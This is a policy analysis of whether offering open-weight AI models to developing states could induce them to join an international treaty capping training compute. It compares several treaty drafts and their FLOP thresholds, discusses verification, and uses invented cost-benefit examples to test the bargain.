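# Offering open AI models to developing states in exchange for joining a treaty that caps training compute

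## What would be exchanged, and between whom

A compute cap is a treaty limit on the total computation that anyone may use to train one artificial intelligence (AI) model. Several proposals for an international AI treaty rely on such a cap to stop developers from building systems that nobody could control, or that would help people make biological weapons or mount severe cyberattacks. The proposals limit computation because the most capable models have so far needed the most of it. Companies in the United States and China train nearly all of those models. These two countries are the chief frontier states, and all others are non-frontier states.

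A cap that bound only the two leading countries would probably not last. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect that the next closest country would catch up, likely in a couple of years. The treaty therefore has to give countries that have never trained a leading model a reason to sign.

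A developing state might join the treaty to get access to AI models. For example, a country with good universities, a few small data centres and no company able to train a leading model could declare its larger clusters of AI chips, let inspectors visit them and promise that nobody on its territory will train a model above the cap. In return, the frontier states would permit their companies to publish capable models trained with less computation than the cap allows (sub-cap models), or even promise that such models will be published. Ministries, hospitals and firms in the country could then download the models, adapt them to local languages and run them on their own machines.

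The country mostly gives up the chance to build a frontier AI industry later. For many countries that chance is worth little in practice, since developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). A country with capital, cheap energy and plenty of engineers gives up much more. Even a poor country may object to signing the chance away. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a policy paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation, Stauffacher (2026) warns that most nations will reject any binding regime that looks like the leaders "pulling up the ladder behind them". He wants risk obligations and access to AI, including open models, negotiated as a single bargain.

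Such an offer is a form of benefit sharing, which GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* defines, in short, as deliberate work to help more countries benefit from AI sooner, economically or socially. Clare, Manning and Dennis, summarising that work, distinguish between sharing resources, access and profits. Publishing a model comes closest to sharing access, since the recipient must still find the chips and electricity to run it and receives none of the developer's income.

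### Training, running and copying a model

The AI models are neural networks. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how strongly its parts act on one another. Training sets these numbers. The developer feeds the model examples, and an algorithm measures how far the model's output misses the training objective and adjusts the weights to reduce the miss. The first and largest stage, pre-training, repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. According to Bengio and colleagues, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller body of data to suit it to a task or change its behaviour. Running the finished model, to answer a question or write a program, for example, is called inference.

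Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part. A cap limits the total FLOP used in a training run but not the speed of training. Someone with few chips could in principle reach any total by training for long enough, and the case for verification depends on how long that would take.

Scher and colleagues use the example of 16 H100s, data-centre chips made by Nvidia, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. One H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision and roughly twice that at 8-bit. At 8-bit, with half their capacity spent on useful work, the 16 chips manage about 1.6e16 FLOP a second. They would take about 6.3e7 seconds, or two years, to reach 1e24 FLOP, the cap in that draft, while 10,000 chips would take a little over a day. Breaking such a cap quickly therefore requires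 thousands of expensive chips, which occupy large buildings, draw a lot of power and come from a supply chain with few manufacturers. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate a data centre of around 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect that finding clusters below 100 could become quite difficult. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also hold that limits on frontier development can be verified and independently audited.

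Inspecting AI training would resemble nuclear inspection, since training and uranium enrichment both take bulky, specialised equipment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for four governing institutions, calls the analogy between the two "highly suggestive".

The analogy does not extend to the finished model, which is a file. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Anyone can copy it without a data centre, and the copy works as well as the original. Hosting sites can take a model down, as Bengio and colleagues note, and this hinders casual users, but nobody can recall copies already stored or posted elsewhere. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a company can open a closed model at any time but can never reverse the release. Their account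 carries some weight because one of the two organisations behind it, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes open models.

The developer also cannot see how the model is used after release. A company that keeps the weights and sells access over the internet can watch for abuse, refuse requests and cut off customers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds that such central monitoring is generally impossible for open weights. Users can also fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards, which are the training or filters meant to stop it from helping with harmful tasks. Fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than pre-training, so it is within reach of a university department that wants a model for a neglected language, as well as people who want to cause harm.

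Scher and colleagues judge it infeasible to stop people from using weights that are already public, so their draft restricts only large further training of those models. A compute-cap treaty can thus control which new models are created, but it has almost no control over a model that has already been published.

Most published models come without their training data and training code, so "open-weight" is a more accurate name for them than "open source". A country that downloads one can use and adapt it but cannot rebuild it. A few projects publish everything, among them Apertus, a Swiss model that Stauffacher recommends as an example of a public good. The difference matters a good deal if the aim is to build expertise in the receiving country.

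### The peaceful-uses bargain

The model for the exchange is the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT; text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs). It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All other members undertake not to receive, make or otherwise acquire such weapons (Article II). They also accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons (Article III). In return, Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information, with consideration for the needs of developing areas. Under Article VI, every party also undertakes to negotiate in good faith on ending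 the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, an obligation that falls mainly on the states that have the weapons. How well the bargain worked is disputed, and Stauffacher reports a widely held view in developing countries that the rich ones under-delivered.

The NPT let the existing nuclear powers keep their arsenals while they negotiated. Under a compute cap, the frontier states would stop training larger models on the same day as everyone else, so they would accept from the start part of the restraint that the NPT's Article VI only promised. They would still keep their chips and engineers and, in some drafts, the large models they had trained before the treaty, so a non-frontier state could reasonably ask whether it was being treated equally.

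### What kind of offer, and below what limit

Much of the disagreement about the exchange comes from running together things that need separate names.

A treaty can permit companies to publish AI models, or it can oblige members to provide them. Article IV of the NPT includes both kinds of term for civilian nuclear power. Its first paragraph leaves each member free to pursue it, and its second obliges the other members to help. A treaty that caps training compute and doesn't mention smaller models only permits companies to publish models below the cap. That permission can be valuable while companies choose to publish, since advanced open-weight models tend to trail the proprietary frontier by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). But a company that publishes its models this year may stop next year, and a country that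 joined the treaty expecting more would have no grounds for complaint.

An obligation to provide models would have to specify who supplies them, how capable they must be, how often newer ones must replace them, and who pays for the machines to run them. Because companies own most of the weights, a frontier state under such an obligation would have to commission models, buy them or compel their release. A softer clause would require the parties only to try to share the benefits. For example, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) has them "collaborate in good-faith" on measures to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally. A clause like this would not secure the "real, funded, and early" access that Stauffacher asks for.

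An inducement also differs from compensation. It makes a state better off joining than staying out, whereas compensation makes up for a loss that the treaty imposes, whether or not it is conditional on joining. To work as an inducement, a benefit normally has to be excludable, meaning that members can withhold it from outsiders. Chips meet this condition. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, states would join a non-proliferation regime partly to retain access to advanced AI chips. Scher and colleagues would bar non-members from owning or operating AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. An open-weight model is not excludable, because a government that refuses to sign can still download it.

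*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, suggests that sharing AI resources and technologies could draw in states that are not at the forefront. That is plausible for resources that can be limited to members. Published weights can be downloaded by non-members too, so the case for them needs a further argument, perhaps that frontier states would publish only if enough others signed, or that only members would get help running the models. Free models might still serve as compensation. They could make the cap fairer and weaken the complaint that leading states are stopping others from catching up, and a government may care about both even if neither decides whether it joins.

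The last confusion is between a model below the compute cap and a model below a dangerous level of capability. The cap limits the number of operations used in training, but the drafters fear what a model can do. Scher and colleagues write that they would rather limit capability directly, but that nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before training. The cap therefore uses compute as a proxy for capability, though the two can diverge in several ways.

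Better training methods are the best-known way to make models more capable without breaching the cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. If that rate held, a run of 1e24 FLOP three years after the treaty began would match one of 2.7e25 FLOP at the start. Researchers compare models from different years using "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better methods. Distillation is another way to gain capability under the cap. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". If the teacher is a large model from before the treaty, the student gains some of the teacher's ability in a run that stays well under the limit.

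Users can also make a published model more capable by fine-tuning it, surrounding it with software that lets it plan and use tools, or giving it more computing time for each answer. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains in capability have increasingly come from such work, done after pre-training or at the time of use. The ability that testers measure on the day of release is therefore closer to the least the model can do than to the most. Miotti's draft calls its thresholds "imperfect proxies" and provides for a review at least once a year. Lowering a threshold can restrain the next model, but not the ones people have already downloaded.

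The capability margin is the gap between what released models can do and the level of capability the treaty is meant to prevent. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should trigger their pre-release checks at more conservative levels for open weights than for closed models, because the usual controls on use are largely gone once the weights are public. The same reasoning applies to a treaty, but the margin must also last as long as the treaty does.

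### Two tests

The offer can be judged by two tests. The first is whether it changes a state's decision to join or, failing that, gives the state something it has been asking for. A state's need for the models may not determine whether it joins. One government might sign because it fears sanctions or AI itself, and regard the models as a courtesy. Another might need the models but stay out of the treaty because it can get them without joining. The second test is whether the capability margin holds as methods improve over the years, both for the models developers tested and for versions users have modified.

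The tests conflict, because a stronger model is worth more to the country that receives it but is also closer to the dangerous level. A treaty could keep a wider margin below that level by allowing the release of only weak models, but these would be worth nothing to a country that can already download better ones.

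## Treaty drafts and policy papers: what has been proposed

Most AI treaty drafts and proposals offer states chips or a general promise to share benefits in exchange for joining. Stauffacher is unusual in proposing that richer countries fund open models as part of the same bargain as binding rules. His rules also apply only above a training-compute threshold at least a hundred times higher than the limit in the strictest drafts. That threshold matters more than any wording about benefits, because it determines whether companies could keep training the kind of open model that developing states download now.

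### A ban on training above 1e24 FLOP

Scher and colleagues published their draft agreement in November 2025. They want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They set the limit on training compute slightly below what was used to train strong models of mid-2025, which leaves some room for training methods to improve.

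Under the draft, anyone may train a model without permission using less than 1e22 FLOP, which 16 H100s would take about a week to reach. Between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP, the developer must report the run in advance, open the code and data to inspection and use only methods from an approved list. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must also approve the run in writing. The draft bans training above 1e24 FLOP, though its technical body may make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. The limit is 1e23 FLOP for further training of a finished model and for any training of a model that existed before the agreement.

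These terms would hardly affect a ministry that wants to adapt a downloaded model to a local language. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) for every token (a word or piece of one). A model with 70 billion parameters could therefore train on about 24 billion tokens before reaching 1e22 FLOP, and about 240 billion before reaching 1e23. Many neglected languages have far less digital text than that.

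A developing state that wanted to train a national model from scratch would need American and Chinese inspectors to approve the run, which would be a bigger obstacle than the cost. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a run at the treaty's limit of 1e24 FLOP would take a single H100 about 11,700 days, or 281,000 hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that comes to roughly $840,000. Staff, data and failed attempts would add to the bill, but many developing states could still afford the largest run the treaty would allow anyone.

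Scher and colleagues suggest offering states that join the treaty security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The specific terms cover hardware. AI chip sales to members are presumed to be allowed, while sales to non-members are presumed to be forbidden. Even a member needs the executive council's unanimous agreement to buy chipmaking machines, and the council initially consists of the United States and China. A state that leaves must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its larger clusters.

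Scher and colleagues also list as an incentive that members can make and own chips without provoking the others. They allow responses to a suspected superintelligence project ranging from sanctions to sabotage and, as a last resort, air strikes. A state therefore benefits from joining partly because it faces less threat of such responses.

Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries. Scher and colleagues mention that members could bar them from doing so, or from using AI models over the internet, though outsiders would still have open-weight models.

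The draft has no clause for or against publishing new models, so a company could release a model trained below the cap. The technical body may test models trained within the limits to decide whether the limits need changing, but a company does not need to pass these tests before releasing a model. Under the article on testing, members also get no access to models they did not train unless the owner grants it. This provision concerns secrecy during tests, but it is the closest the draft comes to a rule on who may have whose models.

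Scher and colleagues do discuss open weights in the commentary and appendices. They count between 50 and 100 models trained above 1e24 FLOP by mid-2025 and expect the weights of many of them to be public by the time the treaty starts. Among steps governments could take now, they recommend that the United States work with China on standards for open weights and on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They do not settle whether a company could publish a large closed model after the treaty starts if it had trained the model beforehand, though such a model might be the most valuable thing a frontier state could offer.

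The preamble to Scher and colleagues' draft agreement follows the NPT's and mentions preserving access to the benefits of AI. But no article creates a duty to supply anything, whereas the NPT's Article IV does so for nuclear energy. An appendix on how the agreement might come about in stages includes "pooled resource mechanisms", so that countries could benefit from AI without each paying for its own full programme. Scher and colleagues call the sequence hypothetical and don't specify what the pool would contain or who would contribute to it.

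A second version of the draft gives smaller states more say. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same limits on training. It would set up an international agency with a conference in which every member has one vote, and a council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected by region. A developer could go ahead with a run in the middle band without a signature from Washington or Beijing if the agency had not replied or asked for more time within 30 days. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of its November draft instead describes a council that is "initially and perhaps ultimately" just the two leading countries.

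The treaty version also lets members contribute to a fund for capacity-building, including beneficial uses of safe AI. If donors chose to pay, the fund might help a health ministry run an open model. However, all members would have to pay towards the agency's regular budget, on a scale based on UN contributions. In the November draft, only council members pay towards it.

Poorer states might object more to the rules on research. The treaty version restricts work that makes AI more efficient to deploy or use, as well as training methods suited to consumer hardware. Countries with few chips need this kind of work. The narrower November draft restricts research that would bring superintelligence materially closer or undermine verification, and it encourages work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis and climate modelling.

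### Existing open models under each limit

A cap of 1e24 FLOP is below the training compute of two open models that people already use. One is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that, according to Gomes (2026) in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, weakened the belief that only rich countries and large multinationals would have advanced AI. Scher and colleagues put its training at about 4e24 FLOP, and that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at about 5e24. Under the cap, people could keep using the copies they had, but nobody could train a successor with as much compute.

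Probably no one could repeat the step that produced R1 either. DeepSeek made R1 by further training an earlier open model, DeepSeek-V3, to reason through problems at length. Scher and colleagues estimate that V3 took about 3e24, which leaves roughly 1e24 for the later training. Both estimates are rounded, but even a fifth of that difference would exceed the 1e23 limit on further training.

The Swiss project Apertus trained two models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, each on about 15 trillion tokens. By the six-operations rule, the smaller took about 7e23 FLOP and the larger about 6e24. Because the larger exceeds the cap in the November draft, that treaty would have allowed the project to train only the smaller one, and only after American and Chinese inspectors had approved it.

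A small model file can also come from a large training run. A model with 8 billion parameters fits on a good desktop computer, but training it on 30 trillion tokens would take about 1.4e24 FLOP and exceed the cap.

| Open-weight model | Training compute (FLOP) | Could be trained under a cap of 1e24? | 1e25? | 1e26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, 8 billion parameters | about 7e23 | yes | yes | yes |
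| DeepSeek-V3 | about 3e24 | no | yes | yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 4e24 | no | yes | yes |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 5e24 | no | yes | yes |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | about 6e24 | no | yes | yes |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters (Meta) | about 3.8e25 | no | no | yes |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and open models released since then may well have used more computation. The offer still depends heavily on where the cap is set, since raising it from 1e24 to 1e25 would allow most of the models in the table. A cap of 1e25 would still have restricted the leading companies. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed that level by 2025, beginning with GPT-4.

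Drafters have proposed thresholds across this whole range. *International Agreements on AI Safety* lists figures from 1e21 to 1e25 FLOP, the highest from the campaign group PauseAI. The figures are not directly comparable because the proposals impose different restrictions above them. Under the *Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation*, for example, only a joint international laboratory could develop models above 1e23 FLOP, and nobody could develop models above 2.5e25. Only the laboratory could lawfully have developed the models in the table, and even it could not have developed Llama. Developing states could download the others only if the laboratory's release rules allowed it.

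### Binding rules from 1e26 FLOP, and open models as public goods

Stauffacher starts from what most countries would accept. In his July 2026 paper, he compares AI with banking after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on shared standards for the banks whose failure could bring down the global system and left the rest of banking regulation to each country. He wants similarly narrow binding rules for AI, covering loss of human control over the most advanced systems and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm.

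These rules would cover models trained with more than about 1e26 to 1e27 FLOP that had also shown capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art. The compute threshold is ten to a hundred times the level at which the European Union presumes a model poses systemic risk. A UN scientific panel would review the threshold at fixed intervals. The binding rules would not cover any model in the table above, and states would decide for themselves how to regulate those models.

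Stauffacher proposes "risk obligations" for the largest systems but does not say that governments must forbid anyone to train them, so his proposal is not strictly a compute cap. The rules would be based on capability and apply equally to American, Chinese, European and open systems, with no exemption for open models. He thinks this equal treatment would let rivals agree to them. A frontier company publishing the weights of a model above the threshold would have to meet the same obligations as its competitors, and perhaps pass a review before release.

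Stauffacher's offer to other states would give priority to helping them fine-tune open models for their own languages, legal systems, farming and health care. He believes fine-tuning brings most of the development benefits at a fraction of the cost of building a model, though he gives no estimate. Groups of countries would also share regional computing centres, much as European physicists share the CERN laboratory. Development banks and multilateral funds would pay to build and maintain open models as public infrastructure.

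He wants lenders to finance electricity, networks, computing and training alongside the models. Donated hardware achieves nothing, he argues, without power, connections and engineers, and about a third of humanity is still offline. He names the next funding rounds of the International Development Association, the World Bank's arm for the poorest countries, as a practical route. He also sees a security benefit in local computing. When attackers struck large data centres in the Gulf in June 2026, he writes, the failures spread to banks, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the fighting. A model running on local machines would have been less exposed to such failures than one reached through a foreign cloud.

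Stauffacher models the bargain on Article IV of the NPT but also treats that article as a warning. To avoid a second promise that rich countries fail to keep, he would judge access commitments by whether they take the form of funded programmes with measurable results. His own proposal is incomplete by that standard, because it includes no sum of money, named donor or timetable and does not specify how capable the models should be or how often newer ones should replace them. A government that signed on these terms would have a stronger political claim than under a vague clause on benefits, but no one would yet owe it a particular model.

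The condition for receiving the models is also loose. Stauffacher wants governments to strike the bargain in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum that first met in Geneva in July 2026. He does not propose reserving the models for signatories, and as public goods they would be available to everyone. Recipient states would also give up little, because hardly any of them could train a model with 1e26 FLOP in the near future. The November draft by Scher and colleagues would require far more restraint and offers no models in return.

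### Chips, good faith and checked hardware

Miotti's proposed treaty has the same nominal cap as the November draft, 1e24 FLOP, but its ban is much broader, covering the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above the cap. A ministry running DeepSeek-R1 would have to delete it. Anyone developing or using a system between 1e21 and 1e24 FLOP would have to show that they followed suitable safeguards, such as security requirements and outside audits. This would include a clinic using the smaller Apertus model.

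Because the ban covers possession, lowering the cap at a yearly review could make a model illegal after a government has built services on it. An open model is therefore a less dependable benefit under this treaty than under the November draft, which lets people keep using models they already have.

Miotti's benefit clause is a single sentence promising good-faith collaboration. It does not specify who would supply the benefits or pay for them, and it does not mention open models. In form, it is closer to the NPT's promise to negotiate on disarmament than to the NPT's duty to share technology.

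Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, with chips as the main reward. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that did not meet the safeguards of a new international agency. This follows Article III of the NPT, which makes nuclear exports depend on inspections. Frontier training could continue under the agreement, with risk checks on the largest runs, currently those above about 1e26 FLOP.

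Belfield thinks the condition would work because chips go out of date within a few years or even months, so a state could not stockpile enough to ignore the agreement for long. Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would need to take part at first, since they control the supply chain. He admits that the scheme could look like another unfair division over who may have a technology, and that large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent it.

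The agency in this plan would also promote access to AI. Belfield gives skills training, computing infrastructure and joint projects for the public good as examples, but not open models. He also reports that before the 2025 AI summit in Paris, the summit's head, Anne Bouverot, called for a €500 million international fund for AI in the public interest and a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing in developing countries.

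Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) makes a similar proposal. It calls on the United States and its allies to regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits with states that would otherwise miss out, and use their control of chips to stop outsiders from undercutting either commitment. GovAI's study of benefit sharing instead sorts the possible offers and leaves governments to combine them with whatever training limits they agree on.

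Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, writes from the perspective of a country that would receive the models. He argues that countries without the means to train large models depend on open weights for an AI capacity of their own, and that restricting such models would push people towards unmonitored channels. His evidence includes a smuggling network that, according to the US Department of Justice, moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The case shows that people can evade controls on chips. It is weaker evidence that they would go to similar lengths for a model, although a model is much easier to smuggle.

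He proposes instead to let model weights circulate widely and build the checks into the hardware. Chips would produce a cryptographic record of their work (attestation), and jobs without such a record could use only a limited amount of computation. An international body with functions like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency would supervise the system. Use of an open model would therefore depend on the machine running it, whether or not the user's government had joined a treaty.

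Many open models, however, do not need special machines. Gomes notes that developers now release small versions for ordinary computers, including several in the Qwen3.5 family in February 2026, and he accepts that older hardware poses a problem for the transition. Reliable checks may also be years away. Scher and colleagues' best estimate was that on-chip mechanisms able to withstand a capable state would take two to five more years, and they knew of no significant progress towards them. Until then, a treaty that relied on such checks would control the large data centres but miss most small users.

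### The terms side by side

Only one of the six proposals below, Stauffacher's, makes open models an explicit part of a bargain over AI risk. Gomes defends access to open models but does not offer it in exchange for a limit on training. The three texts that would ban training above a fixed amount of computation contain no promise of open models. A proposal to exchange open models for a compute cap therefore has to take the cap from these three texts and the offer of open models from elsewhere.

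| Proposal | Limit on training | What other states receive | Condition | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Ban above 1e24 FLOP; approval needed from 1e22; further training up to 1e23 | Chips and infrastructure for permitted uses; security | Membership and inspection; lost on leaving | Existing ones stay in use; new ones below the cap allowed because no clause forbids them |
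| If Anyone Builds It | Same limits | Chips; a vote; possible help from voluntary funds | Membership and inspection; lost on leaving | No promise; new ones below the cap allowed because no clause forbids them |
| Miotti | Ban above 1e24 FLOP, including possession and use; regulation from 1e21 | Good-faith efforts to spread the benefits of safe AI | None stated | Not mentioned; existing ones above the cap become unlawful |
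| Stauffacher | Binding rules, with no stated ban, above about 1e26 to 1e27 FLOP plus demonstrated capability | Funded open models, help with adapting them, shared regional computing | One negotiated bargain, but the models are open to all | Explicitly offered |
| Belfield | No cap; risk checks from about 1e26 FLOP | Advanced chips; help with skills and infrastructure | Compliance with an agency's safeguards | Not among the listed benefits |
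| Gomes | No cap on training; limits on jobs that chips cannot vouch for | Continued access to open weights | Checks built into the hardware | Allowed, subject to those checks |

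## Reasoning and formal models: can a free download persuade a state to join?

Outsiders can download an open model as easily as members can, so its value, however large, does not affect a state's choice between joining and staying out.

### The participation condition

Suppose a state values the open model at V. If it joins, it also gains members-only benefits (M) and some extra security (S), and it bears the cost of accepting the cap and the inspections (C). If it stays out, it suffers whatever penalties the members impose on outsiders (P). Joining is worth V + M + S − C, and staying out is worth V − P. The state does better by joining when

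M + S + P > C

V appears on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels. A refusal to sell chips to outsiders can count as a benefit of membership or as a penalty for staying out, but not both.

S covers only the security that depends on the state's own signature. If the treaty prevents a catastrophe, states that didn't sign escape it too, and a small country may reasonably expect the treaty to succeed or fail whether or not it joins. GovAI describes this as a collective action problem, in which all states may gain from common standards but each still has a reason to ignore them.

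An invented example shows how the condition works, with figures in millions of dollars a year. A country with few chips gains 40 from running an open model on its own machines, whether or not it joins. Joining would bring 3 in extra security, and staying out would cost 5 in lost trade. Inspections and reporting would cost 4, and the government values the lost chance of a frontier AI industry at 8, so C, the total cost of joining, is 12. The country would net 31 by joining and 35 by staying out. The difference would still be 4 if the model were ten times as valuable.

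If members can also run the model at a shared computing centre, and this raises the value the country gets from it to 60, the country ends up with 51 by joining and 35 by staying out. A members-only grant of 5 a year instead would also have been just enough, at 36 to 35. But members-only hosting is worth no more to a state than the price of the same service elsewhere. If outsiders can rent similar computing from a commercial cloud for 3 a year, the country can stay out, pay the rent and end up with 52, which is more than the 51 it would get by joining.

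| Invented case ($ million a year) | Joining | Staying out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open model alone | 31 | 35 | stay out |
| Open model ten times as valuable | 391 | 395 | stay out |
| Members-only grant of 5 added to the open model | 36 | 35 | join |
| Members-only hosting added to the open model | 51 | 35 | join |
| Same hosting, but outsiders can rent the equivalent for 3 | 51 | 52 | stay out |

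GovAI lists five challenges for benefit sharing, and the first, redundancy, is a milder form of this objection. Markets may spread the benefits of AI without any special effort, and by early 2025 most of the world could already download models close to the frontier. The other four challenges are that sharing may prove intractable because it is costly for governments and companies, that it may spread dangerous capabilities, that frontier states may limit it for strategic reasons, and that they may use it to coerce the recipients. Open models reduce the risk of coercion because nobody can threaten to take back a published file, but this also makes it harder to contain any dangerous capabilities the models have.

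### Benefits that only members receive

The hosting example suggests a fix. Everyone may download the model, but only members get what makes it useful, such as computing time, trained staff and money to adapt it. This support matters more as models grow. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, but it recommends at least 64 AI accelerators to run it (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). A country without such machines gets little from the download, so hosting could supply most of the value.

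When the offer includes hosting, the quality of the open model matters again. In the example, the shared computing centre raised the model's value by half, adding 20. If the model were twice as good, the centre would add 40, giving the state a stronger reason to join.

However, complements cost money, and governments have spent little on them so far. According to GovAI, the Export-Import Bank of the United States authorised nearly $8 million from January 2020 to September 2023 to help other countries buy American AI. GovAI also notes that the value of one resource often depends on the others, so a donor may have to supply several at once for any of them to be very useful.

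Justen (2024), in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, makes the general case that the United States should offer other states benefits in exchange for commitments that leave all sides better off, and he cites the Marshall Plan as a precedent. Allies might get monitored access to private frontier models, for example, and in return act at home against the spread of weaponised AI. He sees two uses for such deals. One is to secure the American lead, so that the leading project has room to slow down for safety work. The other is to bring states into a coalition on safe AI development, and only this use has much in common with a compute cap.

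Most of Justen's options leave the provider in control. The United States could offer models one to three generations old, limit how fast they run, or supply computing that recipients can use to run models but not to train them. He classes the weights of frontier models as "power-sharing", a concession that changes the balance between provider and recipient. He thinks a state that must give up an advanced AI programme may insist on such a concession. His argument therefore supports hosted access as an inducement far more than it supports free downloads.

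Withholding help from states that don't join also harms their people. If a poor country's government refuses to sign, its clinics lose the hosting, even though the country may have been unable to break the cap anyway.

### Making release depend on how many states join

Frontier states could instead promise to publish new models only after a certain number of states have ratified the treaty. A government then has to consider the probability, p, that its own signature will decide whether the release happens. The condition becomes

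M + S + P + pV > C

where V is now the value of the promised models over and above what people can already download.

In the invented example, the country was 4 short of joining. If the promised release is worth 40 to it, p, the probability that its signature triggers the release, has to exceed 10%. If the new models are worth only 10 more than the old ones, p has to exceed 40%. Suppose the treaty needs 60 ratifications and 90 states decide independently. The country's signature then triggers the release only if exactly 59 of the other 89 states sign. The chance of that is at most about 9%, when each signs with a probability of about two thirds, so p falls below both thresholds.

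The treaty could name 60 states and require all of them to ratify. Each state's ratification would then be decisive once the others had ratified, but any state could block the release or hold out for better terms.

Frontier states would also have to carry out the threat to withhold their models if only 59 states signed. That would be hard, because companies have commercial reasons to publish and the two leading governments compete for influence abroad. Both already promote open models. Commey cites the US AI Action Plan of July 2025, which supports open-weight models, and a Chinese plan from the same month that calls for open-source communities across borders. If one country withheld its models, the other could gain influence by publishing first, so the threat would be believable only if the treaty bound both.

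A single release gives members no reason to stay, either, because once the weights are public, a state can give notice, leave and keep the model. To give them a reason to stay, conditional release would have to cover a series of models over many years.

### Poor states and middle powers

The cost of joining varies greatly between countries. Suppose the invented country has no realistic prospect of training a model above the cap. Then C no longer includes the 8 for a lost industry and falls to 4, so the country joins without hosting or a grant, by 39 to 35.

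A richer middle power might see a one-in-ten chance of building an AI industry worth $5 billion a year. Joining would then cost it an expected $500 million a year, more than any plausible hosting package would cover. Some countries already have such hopes. In early 2025, GovAI named France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates as home to companies pursuing frontier capabilities.

The level of the cap determines which countries would give up anything significant by joining. Many developing states could afford a training run just above 1e24 FLOP, though it would not produce a frontier model. At $3 per chip-hour, the computing alone would cost $84 million for a run of 1e26 FLOP and $840 million for 1e27, so a higher cap would take far less away from these states.

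Free models are thus least persuasive to the states whose restraint matters most. Middle powers are more likely to ask for chips, security guarantees or a say in decisions, all of which are on Justen's list. He also warns that generous offers could backfire, since a state that expects a reward for slowing down may first speed up to improve its bargaining position. A fixed formula based on population and income would remove that incentive, but it would give a rich middle power far too little to change its mind.

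Having poor states join still helps the treaty somewhat, because developers could otherwise move chips to countries that do not allow inspections. But fairly small members-only benefits, or mild penalties, may be enough to get these states to join.

### Release as the price of general consent

States that negotiate as a group face a different choice from a state deciding alone. While the terms are open, the group can refuse to support any treaty that does not provide models. If the companies would not have published the models anyway, V counts in full, because the group's decision determines whether anyone gets them. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) traces the NPT's promise of civilian technology to this kind of bargaining.

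Once the treaty exists, each state can again take the models without signing. The group's support may still help the treaty indirectly. Governments that consider the terms fair may be more willing to penalise a country that stays out, which raises P for everyone. They may also object less to inspections. GovAI expects wider access to strengthen recipients' support for the rules that leading states favour. This is plausible, but nobody has been able to test it on an AI treaty.

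Offering models as compensation works only if the recipient governments regard them as a concession. If companies were going to publish the models anyway, these governments will probably not give the frontier states much credit for allowing their release.

### Would the releases continue?

Once enough states have joined, the frontier states lose much of their reason to keep publishing models. A government that foresees this will give less weight to the promise of future models when deciding whether to sign. Donors often break promises in foreign aid. In 2023, by GovAI's count, only five of 31 countries in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) exceeded the UN target of spending 0.7% of national income on aid.

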